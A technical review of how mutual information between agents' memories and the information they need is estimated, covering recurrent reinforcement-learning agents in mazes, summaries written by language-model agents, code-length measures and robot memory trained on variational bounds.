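They also ran the procedure on a standard suite of 40 datasets. For 50-dimensional Gaussian variables with 1.62 nats of mutual information, a plain InfoNCE estimate was 1.40 and theirs was 1.60 ± 0.03. On MNIST digits paired by class, with one image rotated and the other covered in noise, they estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs, and the true value was 3.32. The error is 0.13 nats, about a third of MINE's error on raw MNIST in the 2026 benchmark, although the images and critics differed.

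On noisy CIFAR-10 photographs, the estimate from a network trained from scratch was still rising at about 100,000 samples. With a fixed, pre-trained ResNet, the estimate settled quickly at about 3 bits. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes limit the mutual information to 6.64 bits, it settled at about 4 bits. Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute the shortfall to similar classes and treat these values as a practical ceiling. But the ResNet may also have discarded information, in which case the CIFAR-100 photographs share more than 4 bits.

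Compressing the two variables separately can lose the information they share. Suppose 31 of an agent's 32 hidden units track its position and vary widely, while the last stores the maze cue as ±0.1. Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variation, so it might drop the cue. The estimated information about the cue would then be zero, even though the full memory stores it.

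### From test data to an agent's activations

Each benchmark uses a fixed distribution, but an agent's policy determines which pasts it experiences and so which hidden states occur. Early in training, a maze agent may wander and reach the junction after many different pasts, which scatter its hidden states. Later it walks straight there, and the hidden states form two tight clusters. If the memory holds 1 bit at both stages, the estimate might still be 0.4 bits early and 0.9 later, so memory would seem to grow when only the estimator's error had changed.

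A critic trained on data from one policy still gives a valid NWJ lower bound on data from another, because the inequality holds for any critic, but the bound can become much looser. Training a new critic for each policy avoids that problem, though the error may still differ between policies.

Benchmark samples are also independent of one another, unlike steps within an episode. A log of 1,000 episodes with 50 steps each contains 50,000 hidden states but only 1,000 cues. If a researcher splits the log at random, steps from the same episode end up in both the training and the held-out data, and a critic can score well by recognising the episode. The researcher should therefore split the log by whole episodes, both here and in the subsampling check.

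Checks on the agent's own activations can fill some of these gaps. If each hidden state is paired with the cue from an unrelated episode, the estimate should be zero, and if two independent episodes are joined into one sample, it should double. A researcher can also choose a direction in the hidden state, label each state by whether it lies above or below the median in that direction, and flip 10% of the labels at random. The hidden state then holds exactly 0.531 bits about the label, whatever the policy. A real cue may be harder to find than a label defined by a single direction.

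## Recurrent agents whose correct belief can be computed

Benchmark data have a known answer but do not come from an agent. A small environment with known rules can provide a known answer for an agent trained in it, because the rules are enough to compute the belief a perfect agent would hold. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent agents in such environments and used a critic to estimate how much information the agents' hidden states carried about the correct belief.

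### Agents that learn values

The agents learn a Q-function, which gives the total future reward to expect from taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. In the T-maze, a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $0.98^k$, so the treasure's reward of 4 at the end of a 50-step corridor counts as $4 \times 0.98^{50} = 1.46$ at the start.

In a partially observable environment these values depend on the whole history, so a deep recurrent Q-network reads the history step by step and outputs one value per action. Training moves each value towards the reward received plus the discounted best value at the next step. The training loss contains only rewards and values, not the belief.

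A network trained this way could still end up computing the belief, because the two update rules have the same form:

$$M_{t+1} = u(M_t, A_{t-1}, O_t), \qquad B_t = f(B_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, O_t).$$

Here $M_{t+1}$ is the hidden state after the network has processed $O_t$. The quantity of interest is $I(M_{t+1}; B_t)$.

Lambrechts and colleagues compared five recurrent cells: the LSTM, two simpler gated cells (the GRU and the MGU), and two bistable cells (the BRC and the nBRC), whose units can settle in either of two stable states and so hold a value for a long time. Each network had two recurrent layers with a hidden size of 32. They trained each cell four times in each environment and estimated the information at regular intervals during training.

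Three of the environments are T-mazes. One has a 50-step corridor, one has a 100-step corridor, and one has a 50-step corridor where a random move replaces the chosen one 30% of the time. The other two are versions of Mountain Hike, where an agent walks across a two-dimensional landscape towards a summit. The agent observes only its altitude, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, and its reward at each step is its altitude, which is always negative. In the Varying Mountain Hike, the agent also starts facing one of four directions without knowing which.

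### Computing the correct belief

In the mazes the belief is a list with one probability per state, and Bayes' rule updates it exactly. In the version with random moves, an agent that chooses "right" moves right with probability 0.775, stays put with probability 0.15 and moves left with probability 0.075. After one step and the observation Corridor, it must be on the first corridor square. After a second step and another Corridor, it is on the second square with probability 0.84 and still on the first with probability 0.16. After a third, the probabilities are 0.66 for the third square, 0.25 for the second and 0.09 for the first. The correct belief becomes less certain about the agent's position but stays certain about the layout, because the agent has seen the sign and the layout never changes.

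Positions on the mountain are continuous, so no finite list can hold the belief. Lambrechts and colleagues approximate it with a particle filter, which keeps a set of guessed states and repeats these steps:

1. Pick particles at random from the current set, in proportion to their weights.
2. Move each one according to the agent's action, with its own random noise.
3. Weight each one by the probability of the new observation if that particle were the true state.
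4. Rescale the weights so that they add to one.

If the agent reads an altitude of −0.5, a particle at −0.7 gets 14% of the weight of a particle at −0.5. After many steps, the particles cluster in the places that fit all the readings so far.

### A critic for sets of particles

The critic then has to score a hidden state against a set of particles, and the order in which a computer happens to list them should not affect the score. A network with this property is permutation-invariant. Lambrechts and colleagues used an architecture called Deep Sets:

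$$f(m, \mathcal{S}) = \mu\Big(m,\ \rho\Big(\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\psi(s)\Big)\Big).$$

The critic applies a network $\psi$ to each particle and sums the outputs, so the order of the particles doesn't matter. A network $\rho$ turns the sum into a 16-number description of the belief, and $\mu$ scores that description against the hidden state $m$. The critic can learn to keep whichever features of the particle cloud are useful, such as its centre or spread, so there is no need to fit a density to the particles first.

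They trained the critic with MINE on 10,000 pairs of hidden state and belief, in batches of 1,024, and computed the final estimate on the same 10,000 pairs. Reusing the pairs matters little in the noise-free maze, where an agent that walks straight produces only 102 different pairs. On the mountain, every hidden state and particle set is new, so the critic could inflate the estimate by memorising pairs, and there is no reference value to check the estimate against.

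### Information and reward

Return, the discounted sum of rewards in an episode, rose with the estimated information in all five environments. The table gives the linear correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and the rank correlation, which measures only whether networks with more information tend to have a higher return.

| Environment | Linear, all cells | Rank, all cells | Linear, range across cells | Rank, range across cells |
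|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.40–0.78 |
| T-maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.36–0.69 | 0.46–0.71 |
| T-maze, 50 steps, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.37–0.66 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.43–0.74 | 0.14–0.59 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.30–0.67 | 0.23–0.69 |

The LSTM struggled in the mazes and had the least information. Bakker's LSTM, trained with a different learning algorithm, had succeeded in every run at 50 steps. In the 100-step maze the GRU struggled too, and its information rose more slowly than that of the remaining cells.

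No network with less than about 5 bits reached the maximum return in either noise-free maze. With random moves, the best policies had at least 4.5 bits.

The noise-free mazes also allow a check on the estimator, because the maximum mutual information between hidden state and belief is known. In the 50-step maze, the maximum is 6.67 bits, and the estimates for optimal policies peaked near 6.5 bits. In the 100-step maze, which has 202 states, the maximum is 7.66 bits, and the estimates peaked near 7.0 bits.

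Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that the MINE estimates are tight. The 50-step result supports this, since the gap of 0.17 bits is close to the sampling noise, which has a standard deviation of about 0.15 bits for 10,000 shuffled pairs even with the best critic. In the longer maze, the gap of 0.66 bits is about three times the corresponding noise, so either the critic missed some of the information about the belief or the hidden states did not hold all of it.

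### What the 6.67 bits consist of

Of the 6.67 bits, 5.67 describe the agent's position and only 1 describes the layout. The next table compares four imaginary agents in the 50-step maze. All four walk straight to the junction and see the current observation.

| What the agent remembers | Information about the state (bits) | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Position and cue | 6.67 | 1.46 |
| Position only | 5.69 | 0.71 |
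| Cue only | 1.28 | 1.46 |
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.71 |

The agent that remembers only its position has over four times as much information as the agent that remembers only the cue, but earns half as much reward. Its information is also well above the 5-bit minimum that the trained networks seemed to need.

The position bits appear only because the estimate pools all time steps. An agent that walks straight is always on the same square at the same step, so its position is a count of the steps so far. At any single step there are only two possible states, so the information is at most 1 bit. A hidden state that drifted steadily, without responding to any observation, would give a pooled estimate of 5.67 bits.

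A high enough total does imply some memory of the cue. Position can account for at most 5.67 bits, so an agent with 6.5 bits must hold at least 0.83 bits about the layout, averaged over the episode, which matches a memory that is right about 97% of the time. In the 100-step maze, position accounts for up to 6.66 bits, which leaves only 0.34 of the 7.0 bits for the layout. The agents with optimal returns there must have known the cue at the junction, so their behaviour is better evidence of memory than the estimate is.

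The networks probably track their position because Q-learning requires it. The value of walking right rises from 1.46 at the start to 3.92 one square before the junction, and a network can predict these values only if it encodes how far it has come. Lambrechts and colleagues note that the Q-function generally needs a richer summary of the history than the optimal policy does. The 5-bit minimum would then apply to agents trained this way, and the maze itself would not require it.

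A T-maze experiment by Li and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a memory with 16 possible codes to imitate an expert that always takes the same action in the corridor, so recording position would not have improved the imitation. At every corridor length from 5 to 80 steps, the memories that passed their test for holding the cue carried between 1.00 and 1.50 bits in the corridor, against a theoretical minimum of 1 bit. Learning was less reliable in long corridors. At 40 steps, between three and eight of the eight runs passed, depending on the training variant.

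The hidden state also contains the current observation, which is not memory. This hardly matters in the noise-free maze, where the observation alone gives 0.30 bits about the state. It matters more on the mountain, where altitudes range from about −1.2 to 0 and one noisy reading can give up to about 2 bits about the agent's position. In the Varying Mountain Hike, returns rose sharply as the estimate went from 2.5 to 4.5 bits, so a single reading could account for a good part of those estimates.

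### Why information and reward rise together

Each data point in the correlations is one network at one stage of training. Return and information both rise during training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Comparing networks at the same stage is more convincing, and Lambrechts and colleagues report that in the 50-step maze the cells with higher returns at a given episode also had more information. But this compares only five cells, which differ in many other ways.

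Better behaviour can also raise the measured information, because the estimate uses histories that the agent's own policy produces. An agent that stays within the first ten squares visits at most 20 states, so even with a perfect memory its information cannot exceed 4.32 bits. Once it learns to walk to the junction, the limit rises to 6.67 bits. This effect alone may explain some of the apparent 5-bit minimum, because an agent must visit every square to reach the treasure.

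Another experiment helps to rule this out as the whole explanation. Lambrechts and colleagues took GRU agents at successive stages of training and sampled new histories in which a fraction of the actions, from 0% to 100%, were random. At 100% the agent's policy has no influence on the histories, so the distribution of states it visits does not change during training. The information still rose during training at every level of randomness. They give as likely reasons that the Q-function needs a rich summary of the history and that the agents had already seen varied histories, since 20% of their actions during training were exploratory.

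The mutual information fell when the agent moved more randomly, but the paper still concludes that the learned summary generalises reasonably well. The fall does not necessarily mean the memory was worse, because an agent that moves randomly visits different states, which changes the maximum possible information.

The true information may also have risen less than the estimate. In exact arithmetic, even an untrained network almost surely maps different histories to different hidden states, so it would already hold all 6.67 bits for an agent that walks straight through the noise-free maze. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, a network that halves its trace of the sign at every step loses it after about 24 steps. Training therefore probably both keeps histories from merging and moves their hidden states far enough apart for the critic to distinguish them. The estimate cannot separate these effects.

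Showing that memory causes reward requires changing the memory. Lambrechts's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, which reprints the study, also describes an experiment that does this. Before training, a "warmup" procedure adjusts a recurrent network so that it has as many stable resting states as possible. Networks prepared this way remembered for longer and learned better. This is evidence that the ability to remember helps learning, although the procedure raises the number of stable states rather than the information about the belief. The 2022 study proposes a more direct test, adding the MINE estimate to the training objective so that the network maximises its information about the belief while it learns to act.

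### Variables that don't matter

The memory of an agent that recorded everything would also have high mutual information with the belief. To see whether training favours remembering useful information, Lambrechts and colleagues added one or four extra variables to the environments. Each follows a Gaussian random walk whose initial value and steps both have variance 1. The agent observes each variable with noise of variance 1, and none of them affects the reward.

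For the GRU, information about the original, relevant variables rose during training, while information about the irrelevant ones fell. With four irrelevant variables in the 50-step maze, however, information about the irrelevant variables was still higher than information about the relevant ones at the end of training.

The amount of irrelevant information is less surprising given how much is available. The error variance of the best possible estimate of a random walk from these readings soon settles at 0.62, while the variance of the walk itself keeps growing. At step $t$, the history therefore holds about $\tfrac12\log_2\big((t+1)/0.62\big)$ bits about the current value. Averaged over a 51-step episode, that is 2.5 bits per variable, or 10 bits for four, compared with at most 6.67 bits about the maze. The GRU could discard a good part of the irrelevant information and still hold more of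 it than relevant information.

By the same formula, shorter episodes could also contribute to the fall. An agent that never takes a turn at the junction stays in the maze until the limit of 150 steps, and the available information over that episode averages 3.3 bits per variable. As agents learn to finish in 51 steps, this average drops by about a quarter without any forgetting. But the measured information about irrelevant variables kept falling long after the agents had reached the optimal policy and episodes had stopped getting shorter. That later fall is better evidence that agents learn to discard information they don't need.

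With four irrelevant variables, neither the LSTM nor the BRC reached a near-optimal return in the maze. The BRC's information about the relevant variables did not rise, and its information about irrelevant ones did not fall even when there was only one irrelevant variable.

### Beliefs in networks that only predict reward

*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar question in a setting that avoids some of these problems. Its recurrent networks predict future reward but take no actions, so the kind of history a network receives doesn't depend on how well it has learned.

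The tasks come from experiments in which a mouse smells an odour and receives a drink between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. In one version, the drink does not arrive in 10% of trials, so the mouse should become less sure that it is coming as time passes. The correct belief covers 25 states, which represent the time elapsed in each phase of a trial. Hennig and colleagues trained 12 GRU networks with 50 units on each version and fitted a linear map from hidden states to beliefs. On new trials, the map explained 61% of the variance of the beliefs when every trial was rewarded and 67% when some were not. For untrained networks, the figures were 38% and 41%.

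They also trained a classifier to predict the true state from the hidden state, and compared its average log probability on new trials with that of the exact belief. Adding the entropy of the state to either score gives a decoder bound on mutual information. The entropy is the same in both bounds, so the difference between the scores is an upper bound on how much of the available information the hidden state is missing. The trained networks scored close to the exact belief and much higher than untrained ones.

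However, networks with only two units learned to predict reward accurately even though their hidden states encoded the beliefs notably less well than those of larger networks. Similarly, the cue-only agent in the maze performs perfectly with a small part of the belief.

Networks with untrained recurrent weights could also do well, which is a problem for any study of this kind. When Hennig and colleagues chose the scale of these random weights carefully and trained only a linear output, the networks predicted reward nearly as well as fully trained ones, and a linear map could recover the beliefs from them. The two groups differed only in how the hidden state changed over time. An exact belief takes longer to return to its resting state after an odour than after a reward, and the same was true of the hidden state in every trained network. The best random networks took around 200 steps after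 either event, while the exact belief takes about 15 after an odour.

### Memory without training

Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, tested how well agents perform with an untrained memory. They gave a recurrent unit random weights, froze it, and trained only the layers around it. In one GRU agent, this reduced the trained parameters from 1.12 million to 332,000. The frozen agents recalled information over hundreds of steps and were competitive with fully trained ones on a wide range of tasks, including 18 environments from the POPGym memory benchmark and control from images, with modest losses in a few cases. In earlier work they cite, agents with frozen networks failed on tasks that require counting.

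A frozen network can remember because each observation leaves a trace that fades at a fixed rate. In a linear recurrent unit with a decay factor of 0.99 per step, 61% of the maze sign's trace remains after 50 steps, and later layers can learn to read it. With a decay factor of 0.9, only 0.5% remains.

*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear recurrent memory can hold the full belief in some environments. When the state changes deterministically, the paper's linear recurrent filter exactly reproduces the logarithms of the belief's probabilities, up to a constant. If each state has only one possible predecessor, the filter's value for a state is a running sum of the log probabilities of the observations along the path to it, and a linear recurrence can compute a running sum. When transitions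 are nearly deterministic, a second filter identifies the true state with an error that shrinks towards zero.

Neither of these 2026 studies estimates mutual information, but they and the random networks of Hennig and colleagues suggest a baseline for the maze measurements. One could feed the same histories to the network before and after training, and to a frozen network in which only the output layers were trained on the task. If the frozen network earned the full reward with less information about the belief, the trained network's extra information would be a by-product of training and not the reason for its success.

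## Information kept in the summaries that language-model agents write

A recurrent agent's memory state is a vector, but an agent built on a language model often stores its history as text. The model can read only a limited amount at once and becomes less accurate on long inputs, so the agent replaces its transcript with a summary. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) describes several such agents. MEM1 rewrites a constant-size note at every turn, merging in the new observation. ReSum periodically condenses its history of web searches into a short statement of progress.

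Let $Z$ be the text the model reads and $M$ the summary it writes. The stored information is then $I(M;Z)$. Unlike the hidden state of a recurrent network, a summary of limited length cannot hold infinite information. A language model computes the probability of every token it writes, so $p(m\mid z)$ is known. The unknown term is $p(m)$, the probability of the summary averaged over everything the model might have read. *MemCoRe* (2026), a memory design for agents, includes the mutual information between history and memory in its objective but treats it as intractable to compute for text. It relies instead on judging whether each new item is redundant, complementary or novel.

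### Comparing a summary's probability across documents

He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, estimate the information from samples. They study pairs of models in which a small "compressor" reads a long document and writes a summary, and a larger "predictor" answers a question from the summary alone. They treat the compressor as a noisy channel between the document and the predictor. From $N$ documents $z_1,\ldots,z_N$, the compressor writes $J$ summaries of each, and the estimate is

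$$\hat I = \frac{1}{NJ}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log\frac{p(m_{ij}\mid z_i)}{\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}p(m_{ij}\mid z_l)}.$$

In the paper's notation, $X$ is the document and $Z$ is the summary. The estimator is InfoNCE with a known conditional density, so it needs no trained critic, and the $N$ documents are the candidates. It therefore cannot exceed $\log N$, which the paper also proves. Writing more summaries of each document reduces the noise but does not raise this limit.

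He and colleagues call the estimator unbiased, which is true if these $N$ documents are the only ones, all are equally likely, and the compressor supplies its own probabilities. The estimate then equals, on average, the mutual information between document and summary, which is at most the entropy of a choice among $N$ documents. For the much larger set of documents that a compressor might have to read, the estimate is too low on average.

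For most of their results, He and colleagues took the probabilities from a substitute model instead of the compressor, because models with 1 to 3 billion parameters sometimes gave high probability to nonsense. The substitute had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from a different family than the compressor. Qwen-2.5-7B scored the summaries of Llama compressors, and Llama-3.1-8B scored those of Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 compressors. He and colleagues list the substitution as a possible source of bias. In InfoNCE terms, the substitute is an imperfect critic, and since the inequality holds for any critic, it can only lower the estimate on average.

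Changing the substitute shifted the curves up or down by a roughly constant amount without changing their shape. Trends within a model family are therefore more reliable than comparisons between Llama and the other families, because part of any gap between them could come from the different substitutes.

### Five datasets and their ceilings

The main experiments use compressors from the Llama-3, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The number of documents in each dataset sets the ceiling for that dataset, and the paper lists these numbers in an appendix.

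| Dataset | Text to summarise | $N$ | Ceiling (bits) | Result for the information estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | synthetic patient records of 5,090 to 6,754 words | 20 | 4.32 | Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 reach the ceiling at the largest sizes; Llama stays far below |
| FinanceBench | 21,500-token excerpts from company filings | 20 | 4.32 | levels off at about 3 billion parameters |
| QASPER | research papers of up to 16,000 tokens | 20 | 4.32 | up to 1.5 times higher with 8 billion parameters |
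| FineWeb | web pages of 15,000 to 28,000 tokens | 100 | 6.64 | higher estimates go with better-predicted answers |
| WildChat | ten chats for each of 100 invented users | 100 | 6.64 | not reported |

The WildChat task most closely resembles an agent's use of memory, because the compressor summarises a user's earlier conversations without knowing what the user will ask next. On this task, He and colleagues report only that memories from larger compressors made the answers somewhat easier to predict.

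### What an estimate at the ceiling means

The formula measures how well a summary identifies which of the $N$ documents the compressor read. It equals $\log N$ minus the average log loss of guessing that document from the summary. A summary that reaches the ceiling of $\log N$ might contain everything in its document, or only enough to distinguish it from the others.

Qin and Zhang (2026) found in *Agentic System as Compressor* that a small language model needs 0.742 bits per byte to encode Wikipedia text. At that rate, the shortest patient record, with about 30,000 characters, holds over 20,000 bits. An estimate of 4.32 bits therefore cannot show that a summary kept all the information in the record.

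A summary needs very little information to identify its document. If a summary is $r$ times as probable given its own document as given each of the other 19, it contributes $\log_2\frac{20r}{r+19}$ bits, which is 2.79 bits for $r = 10$, 4.07 for $r = 100$ and 4.29 for $r = 1{,}000$. In a summary of 100 tokens, a ratio of 1,000 requires each token to be 7% more probable on average. A patient's name and one date would probably be enough to reach that ratio.

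A summary can score high on mutual information with its source and still omit what a question needs. In an example from He and colleagues, the question was which cardiac procedure a Mr. Fisher had in May 1995. His record lists a coronary stent, but the summary described his hospital stay in March 2020, with the exact dates and the drugs he received, and did not mention the stent, so the predictor could not answer. The summary should still score close to the ceiling, because those details match only his record. Summaries with nothing relevant to the question made up 33.3% of compressor errors. Another 36.3% contained a wrong answer, and the rest left out part of the right one.

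Two other results fit this reading. The estimates levelled off mainly on datasets whose documents differ a lot and are easiest to tell apart. They also hardly changed when the researchers asked for summaries of 3, 6 or 9 sentences. A measure of everything a summary holds would normally rise with its length, though the researchers take the stability as a sign of robustness. Another possible explanation is that three sentences were enough to answer the questions, since accuracy hardly changed either.

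An estimate below the ceiling is harder to interpret because a single summary's contribution has no lower limit. A summary that is 1,000 times as probable given one wrong document as given its own contributes −5.65 bits, which more than cancels the contribution of a perfect summary. A few summaries that fit the wrong document can therefore lower the average as much as many that each lost some detail.

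### When the question already identifies the document

In the question-answering tasks, the compressor sees the question $Q$ before it writes, so He and colleagues try to estimate $I(M;Z\mid Q)$ by conditioning every probability in the formula on $Q$. But conditional mutual information also requires the $N$ documents to be ones that could occur with that question, and the paper describes drawing them from the whole dataset, with no new draw for each question.

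This is the same problem as shuffling actions across episodes without holding the current observation fixed. The estimate is then a lower bound on

$$I(Z;M,Q) = I(Z;Q) + I(Z;M\mid Q),$$

which includes what the question alone reveals about the document. The LongHealth questions that the paper prints all name the patient. If every question does, it determines which of the 20 records the compressor read, so $I(Z;M\mid Q)$ is zero, and the whole estimate is information that the question already gave.

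Suppose the documents are numbered logs of 20 maze episodes, and the question is which way the sign pointed in episode 7. The summary "in episode 7 the sign pointed up" is very improbable given any other log, so it scores 4.32 bits. The summary "episode 7 took 51 steps" also scores 4.32 bits, though it doesn't mention the sign. A better test would keep the question fixed and use two versions of the log for episode 7, identical except for the sign. The first summary would then score 1 bit and the second zero. Similarly, one could write 20 versions of Mr. Fisher's record, each with a different cardiac procedure. An estimate near 4.32 bits would then show that the summaries preserve the answer.

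Summaries written without a question, as for WildChat, avoid this problem, though not the ceiling.

### Bits per token and the link to performance

The best-known result is that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 compressor conveys 5.5 times as many bits per token as the 1.5-billion-parameter version. (The figure is 5.4 in the conference version, which He and colleagues published in 2026.) According to the abstract, the larger model's summaries are also 4.6 times shorter. If both ratios describe the same summaries, each summary from the larger model contains only about 1.2 times as much information in total, and most of the gain in bits per token comes from the summaries being shorter.

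When the mutual information estimate is at its ceiling, bits per token depends only on the summary's length. A 400-token summary that identifies its document scores 0.011 bits per token, a 100-token one 0.043, and a five-token summary with just the patient's name 0.86. A designer who followed the paper's advice to "optimize for information density" could end up preferring the five-token summary. The paper also draws the ceiling at the natural logarithm of $N$, so its "bits" are probably nats, which does not affect the ratios.

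The evidence for larger compressors does not depend on these estimates. On LongHealth, moving from the smallest Qwen-2.5 compressor to the 7-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by 60%, while moving from a 70-billion-parameter predictor to a 405-billion-parameter one raised it by 12%. These results support putting computation into the compressor, at least for these models and questions.

The claim that mutual information predicts performance rests mainly on a correlation of −0.84 with perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the correct answer from the summary. The introduction attributes this correlation to the information rate, but the plot shows mutual information, which accounts for 71% of the variance in perplexity for Llama compressors on FineWeb. These compressors come in three sizes, and larger models could write summaries that are both easier to identify and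 more useful, so the correlation does not separate the effect of information from that of model size. Comparing compressors of the same size would be a stronger test.

He and colleagues also fit curves of error rate against bits per token. Each curve has three free parameters, and there are only three compressor sizes for Llama, so a close fit is weak evidence for the curve's shape. In *What Does Information Theory Say About Designing Agentic Systems?* (2025), their summary for a wider audience, they acknowledge that mutual information is still hard to estimate for language models.

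### Counting bits by code length

If a question determines the document, the conditional mutual information is zero, but a model that has never seen the document still lacks the answer. Code length measures this uncertainty relative to a particular model. It is the length of the message an encoder must send so that a decoder with the same language model and tools can reconstruct a target, such as the correct answer. Arithmetic coding, a standard method, encodes a target to which the model assigns probability $p$ in fewer than $-\log_2 p + 2$ bits.

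Qin and Zhang use this to measure the value of each part of an agentic system as the number of bits by which it shortens the average message. In chess, a tool that lists the legal moves cut the message from 9.8 to 6.5 bits per move. Their retrieval experiment, which is closer to memory, uses a language model with 0.8 billion parameters and 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage.

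| Text available to the model | Average code length of the answer (bits) |
|---|---|
| No useful documents | 24.46 |
| Two irrelevant passages | 21.52 |
| All ten passages, two of them relevant | 7.34 |
| The two relevant passages only | 6.17 |

The relevant passages saved 18.3 bits on average and helped on every question. An InfoNCE estimate would need about 320,000 documents for its ceiling to reach that value. Irrelevant passages also saved about 3 bits, shortening the message for 76 questions and lengthening it for 24. A fair baseline for memory is therefore probably irrelevant text of the same length, not an empty prompt.

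This saving is a difference of two log losses, like the usual estimate of memory use, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information. It also depends on the model, and would be smaller for a larger model that could already predict some of the answers without the documents. But the method is easy to apply to summaries, by measuring the code length of the correct answer with no memory, with the summary and with the full transcript. A summary that identified Mr. Fisher but left out his stent would save few bits, even if its InfoNCE score were high.

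The result depends on the choice of target. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) argues that an agent's memory should preserve what later decisions need rather than a faithful description of the past. The code length of an answer or an action fits that aim, but an average over typical questions can still hide the loss of a fact that the agent rarely needs. *What to Keep, What to Forget* makes a similar criticism of using reinforcement learning to train agents to summarise, which rewards average performance.

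Code length also gives an upper bound on the information in a summary, because that information cannot exceed the summary's entropy, and the entropy cannot exceed the average code length under any language model. Qin and Zhang tested summaries on 64 short children's stories. Their encoder sends a summary and a random seed, from which a model regenerates the story, and another language model judges whether the characters, events, conflict and ending match the original. Encoding a story word for word took 445.5 bits on average. The summary and seed together took 175.3 bits when the encoder chose among 8 candidate summaries and 127.5 when it chose among 64. The seed takes 3 bits, so the shortest accepted summaries hold at most about 124 bits on average.

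The count therefore depends on how hard the encoder searches and how strict the judge is. Code lengths necessarily rose with each stricter standard, because a stricter judge accepts only some of the candidates that a looser one accepts. Qin and Zhang describe the experiments as small and exploratory, and warn against applying the numbers to deployed systems. The story results also depend on the judge's errors.

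## Robot memories trained on a variational bound

Barber and Agakov devised the decoder bound to maximise information, and researchers have since used it to train agents. The agents learn to act or remember in ways that raise it, and training them does not require knowing the bound's value in bits.

### Rewarding an agent for influence

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, combined the bound with deep networks to train agents that received no reward from their environment. The agents sought out states with high empowerment, which is the most information that a sequence of actions can carry about the state it leads to:

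$$\max_{\omega}\; I(A_t,\ldots,A_{t+4};\,S_{t+5}\mid S_t),$$

where $\omega$ is the distribution from which the agent draws its five actions. Empowerment is high where the agent can reach many different states and choose reliably among them. A decoder network looks at the first and last states and guesses the actions in between. The entropy of the actions, so often the unknown term, is no obstacle here because the agent controls their distribution.

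In small grid worlds, Mohamed and Rezende could compute the exact values by enumeration. In a two-room world, the true values were roughly between 1.5 and 3 nats. Their estimates were about 0.08 nats lower and explained 90% of the variance in the true values. An individual estimate can exceed the true value because the estimates come from a further network fitted to the solution of the bound. Working from images alone, agents that sought empowerment built brick walls to stop flowing lava.

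Empowerment concerns the future and takes the current state as given, so it does not measure memory. In the middle of the T-maze's corridor, an agent can reach 11 squares within five steps, so its empowerment is $\log_2 11 = 3.46$ bits whether or not it remembers the sign.

*Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) uses the same decoder bound to reward robots for behaviour that reveals which of several skills they are using, which yields varied training data. *From Verbatim to Gist* (2026) trains a video agent's memory with a decoder bound on its information about a target and an upper bound on its information about the input. *MaxIM* (2026) uses the decoder bound to train a model that updates a summary step by step, and rejects InfoNCE because its estimates cannot exceed log K.

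### Kept and discarded information

Yu and colleagues use the decoder bound to choose what a robot keeps from its camera history. Their method, Divide-and-Remember (D&R), learns from demonstrations, so $A_t$ is the demonstrator's action. The memory state is a function of the past, and the chain rule for mutual information then gives

$$I(A_t;Z_t\mid O_t)=\underbrace{I(A_t;M_t\mid O_t)}_{\text{kept}}+\underbrace{I(A_t;Z_t\mid O_t,M_t)}_{\text{discarded}}.$$

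The left side depends only on the demonstrations, so every bit added to the kept part comes out of the discarded part.

In one task, a robot watches a video of a cube being moved to a target by lifting, pushing or hooking it with a stick, and must then move the cube the same way. If the three methods are equally likely and the next action depends on the method shown, the past provides $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits of information about that action. A memory that records only whether the cube was lifted keeps 0.92 bits and loses 0.67.

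Yu and colleagues conclude that the best memory keeps everything the demonstrator's action depends on. This is trivially true if the memory has no size limit, since it could keep the whole past, but even the best memory of limited size may discard something useful.

The policy $\pi$ serves as the decoder:

$$I(A_t;M_t\mid O_t)\ge h(A_t\mid O_t)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(A_t\mid O_t,M_t)\big].$$

Because the entropy term is constant, training the policy and memory together to predict the demonstrated actions raises the bound, without anyone labeling what is worth remembering.

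Yu and colleagues criticise memories that keep the parts of the image that changed most. The information a past frame adds about the action is at most the frame's entropy given the current frame, and it can be far smaller. For example, a change in lighting alters every pixel but has no bearing on the action, while an important button press may be barely visible.

However, any memory trained on the action loss has the same objective as D&R, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. D&R differs in that it keeps selected pieces of the original images, while other methods compress the past into new vectors.

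### Selecting 64 tokens

The pieces are tokens, vectors that each describe a patch of an image. In the main experiments, D&R chooses 64 of them as follows:

1. Take 32 evenly spaced frames from the past. A fixed image encoder turns each into 16 tokens, which makes 512 in all.
2. Divide the tokens, in time order, into eight blocks of 64.
3. Join neighbouring blocks into four slices of 128. A small transformer, the selector, scores every token in a slice, and the 64 with the highest scores survive.
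4. Join the survivors into two slices of 128 and select 64 from each.
5. Join those and select the final 64, which the policy reads alongside the current images.

The same selector does all seven selections, so a longer history needs more runs but no more parameters. If the number of tokens doesn't divide evenly, the algorithm puts the largest possible complete block first. For example, it splits 320 tokens into 256 and 64.

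Choosing the 64 highest-scoring tokens gives no useful gradient, because a small change in a score usually leaves the choice unchanged. Training therefore uses the actual choice to compute the action, but treats it as a smooth function of the scores to compute gradients. Random noise added to the scores makes the selector try different tokens.

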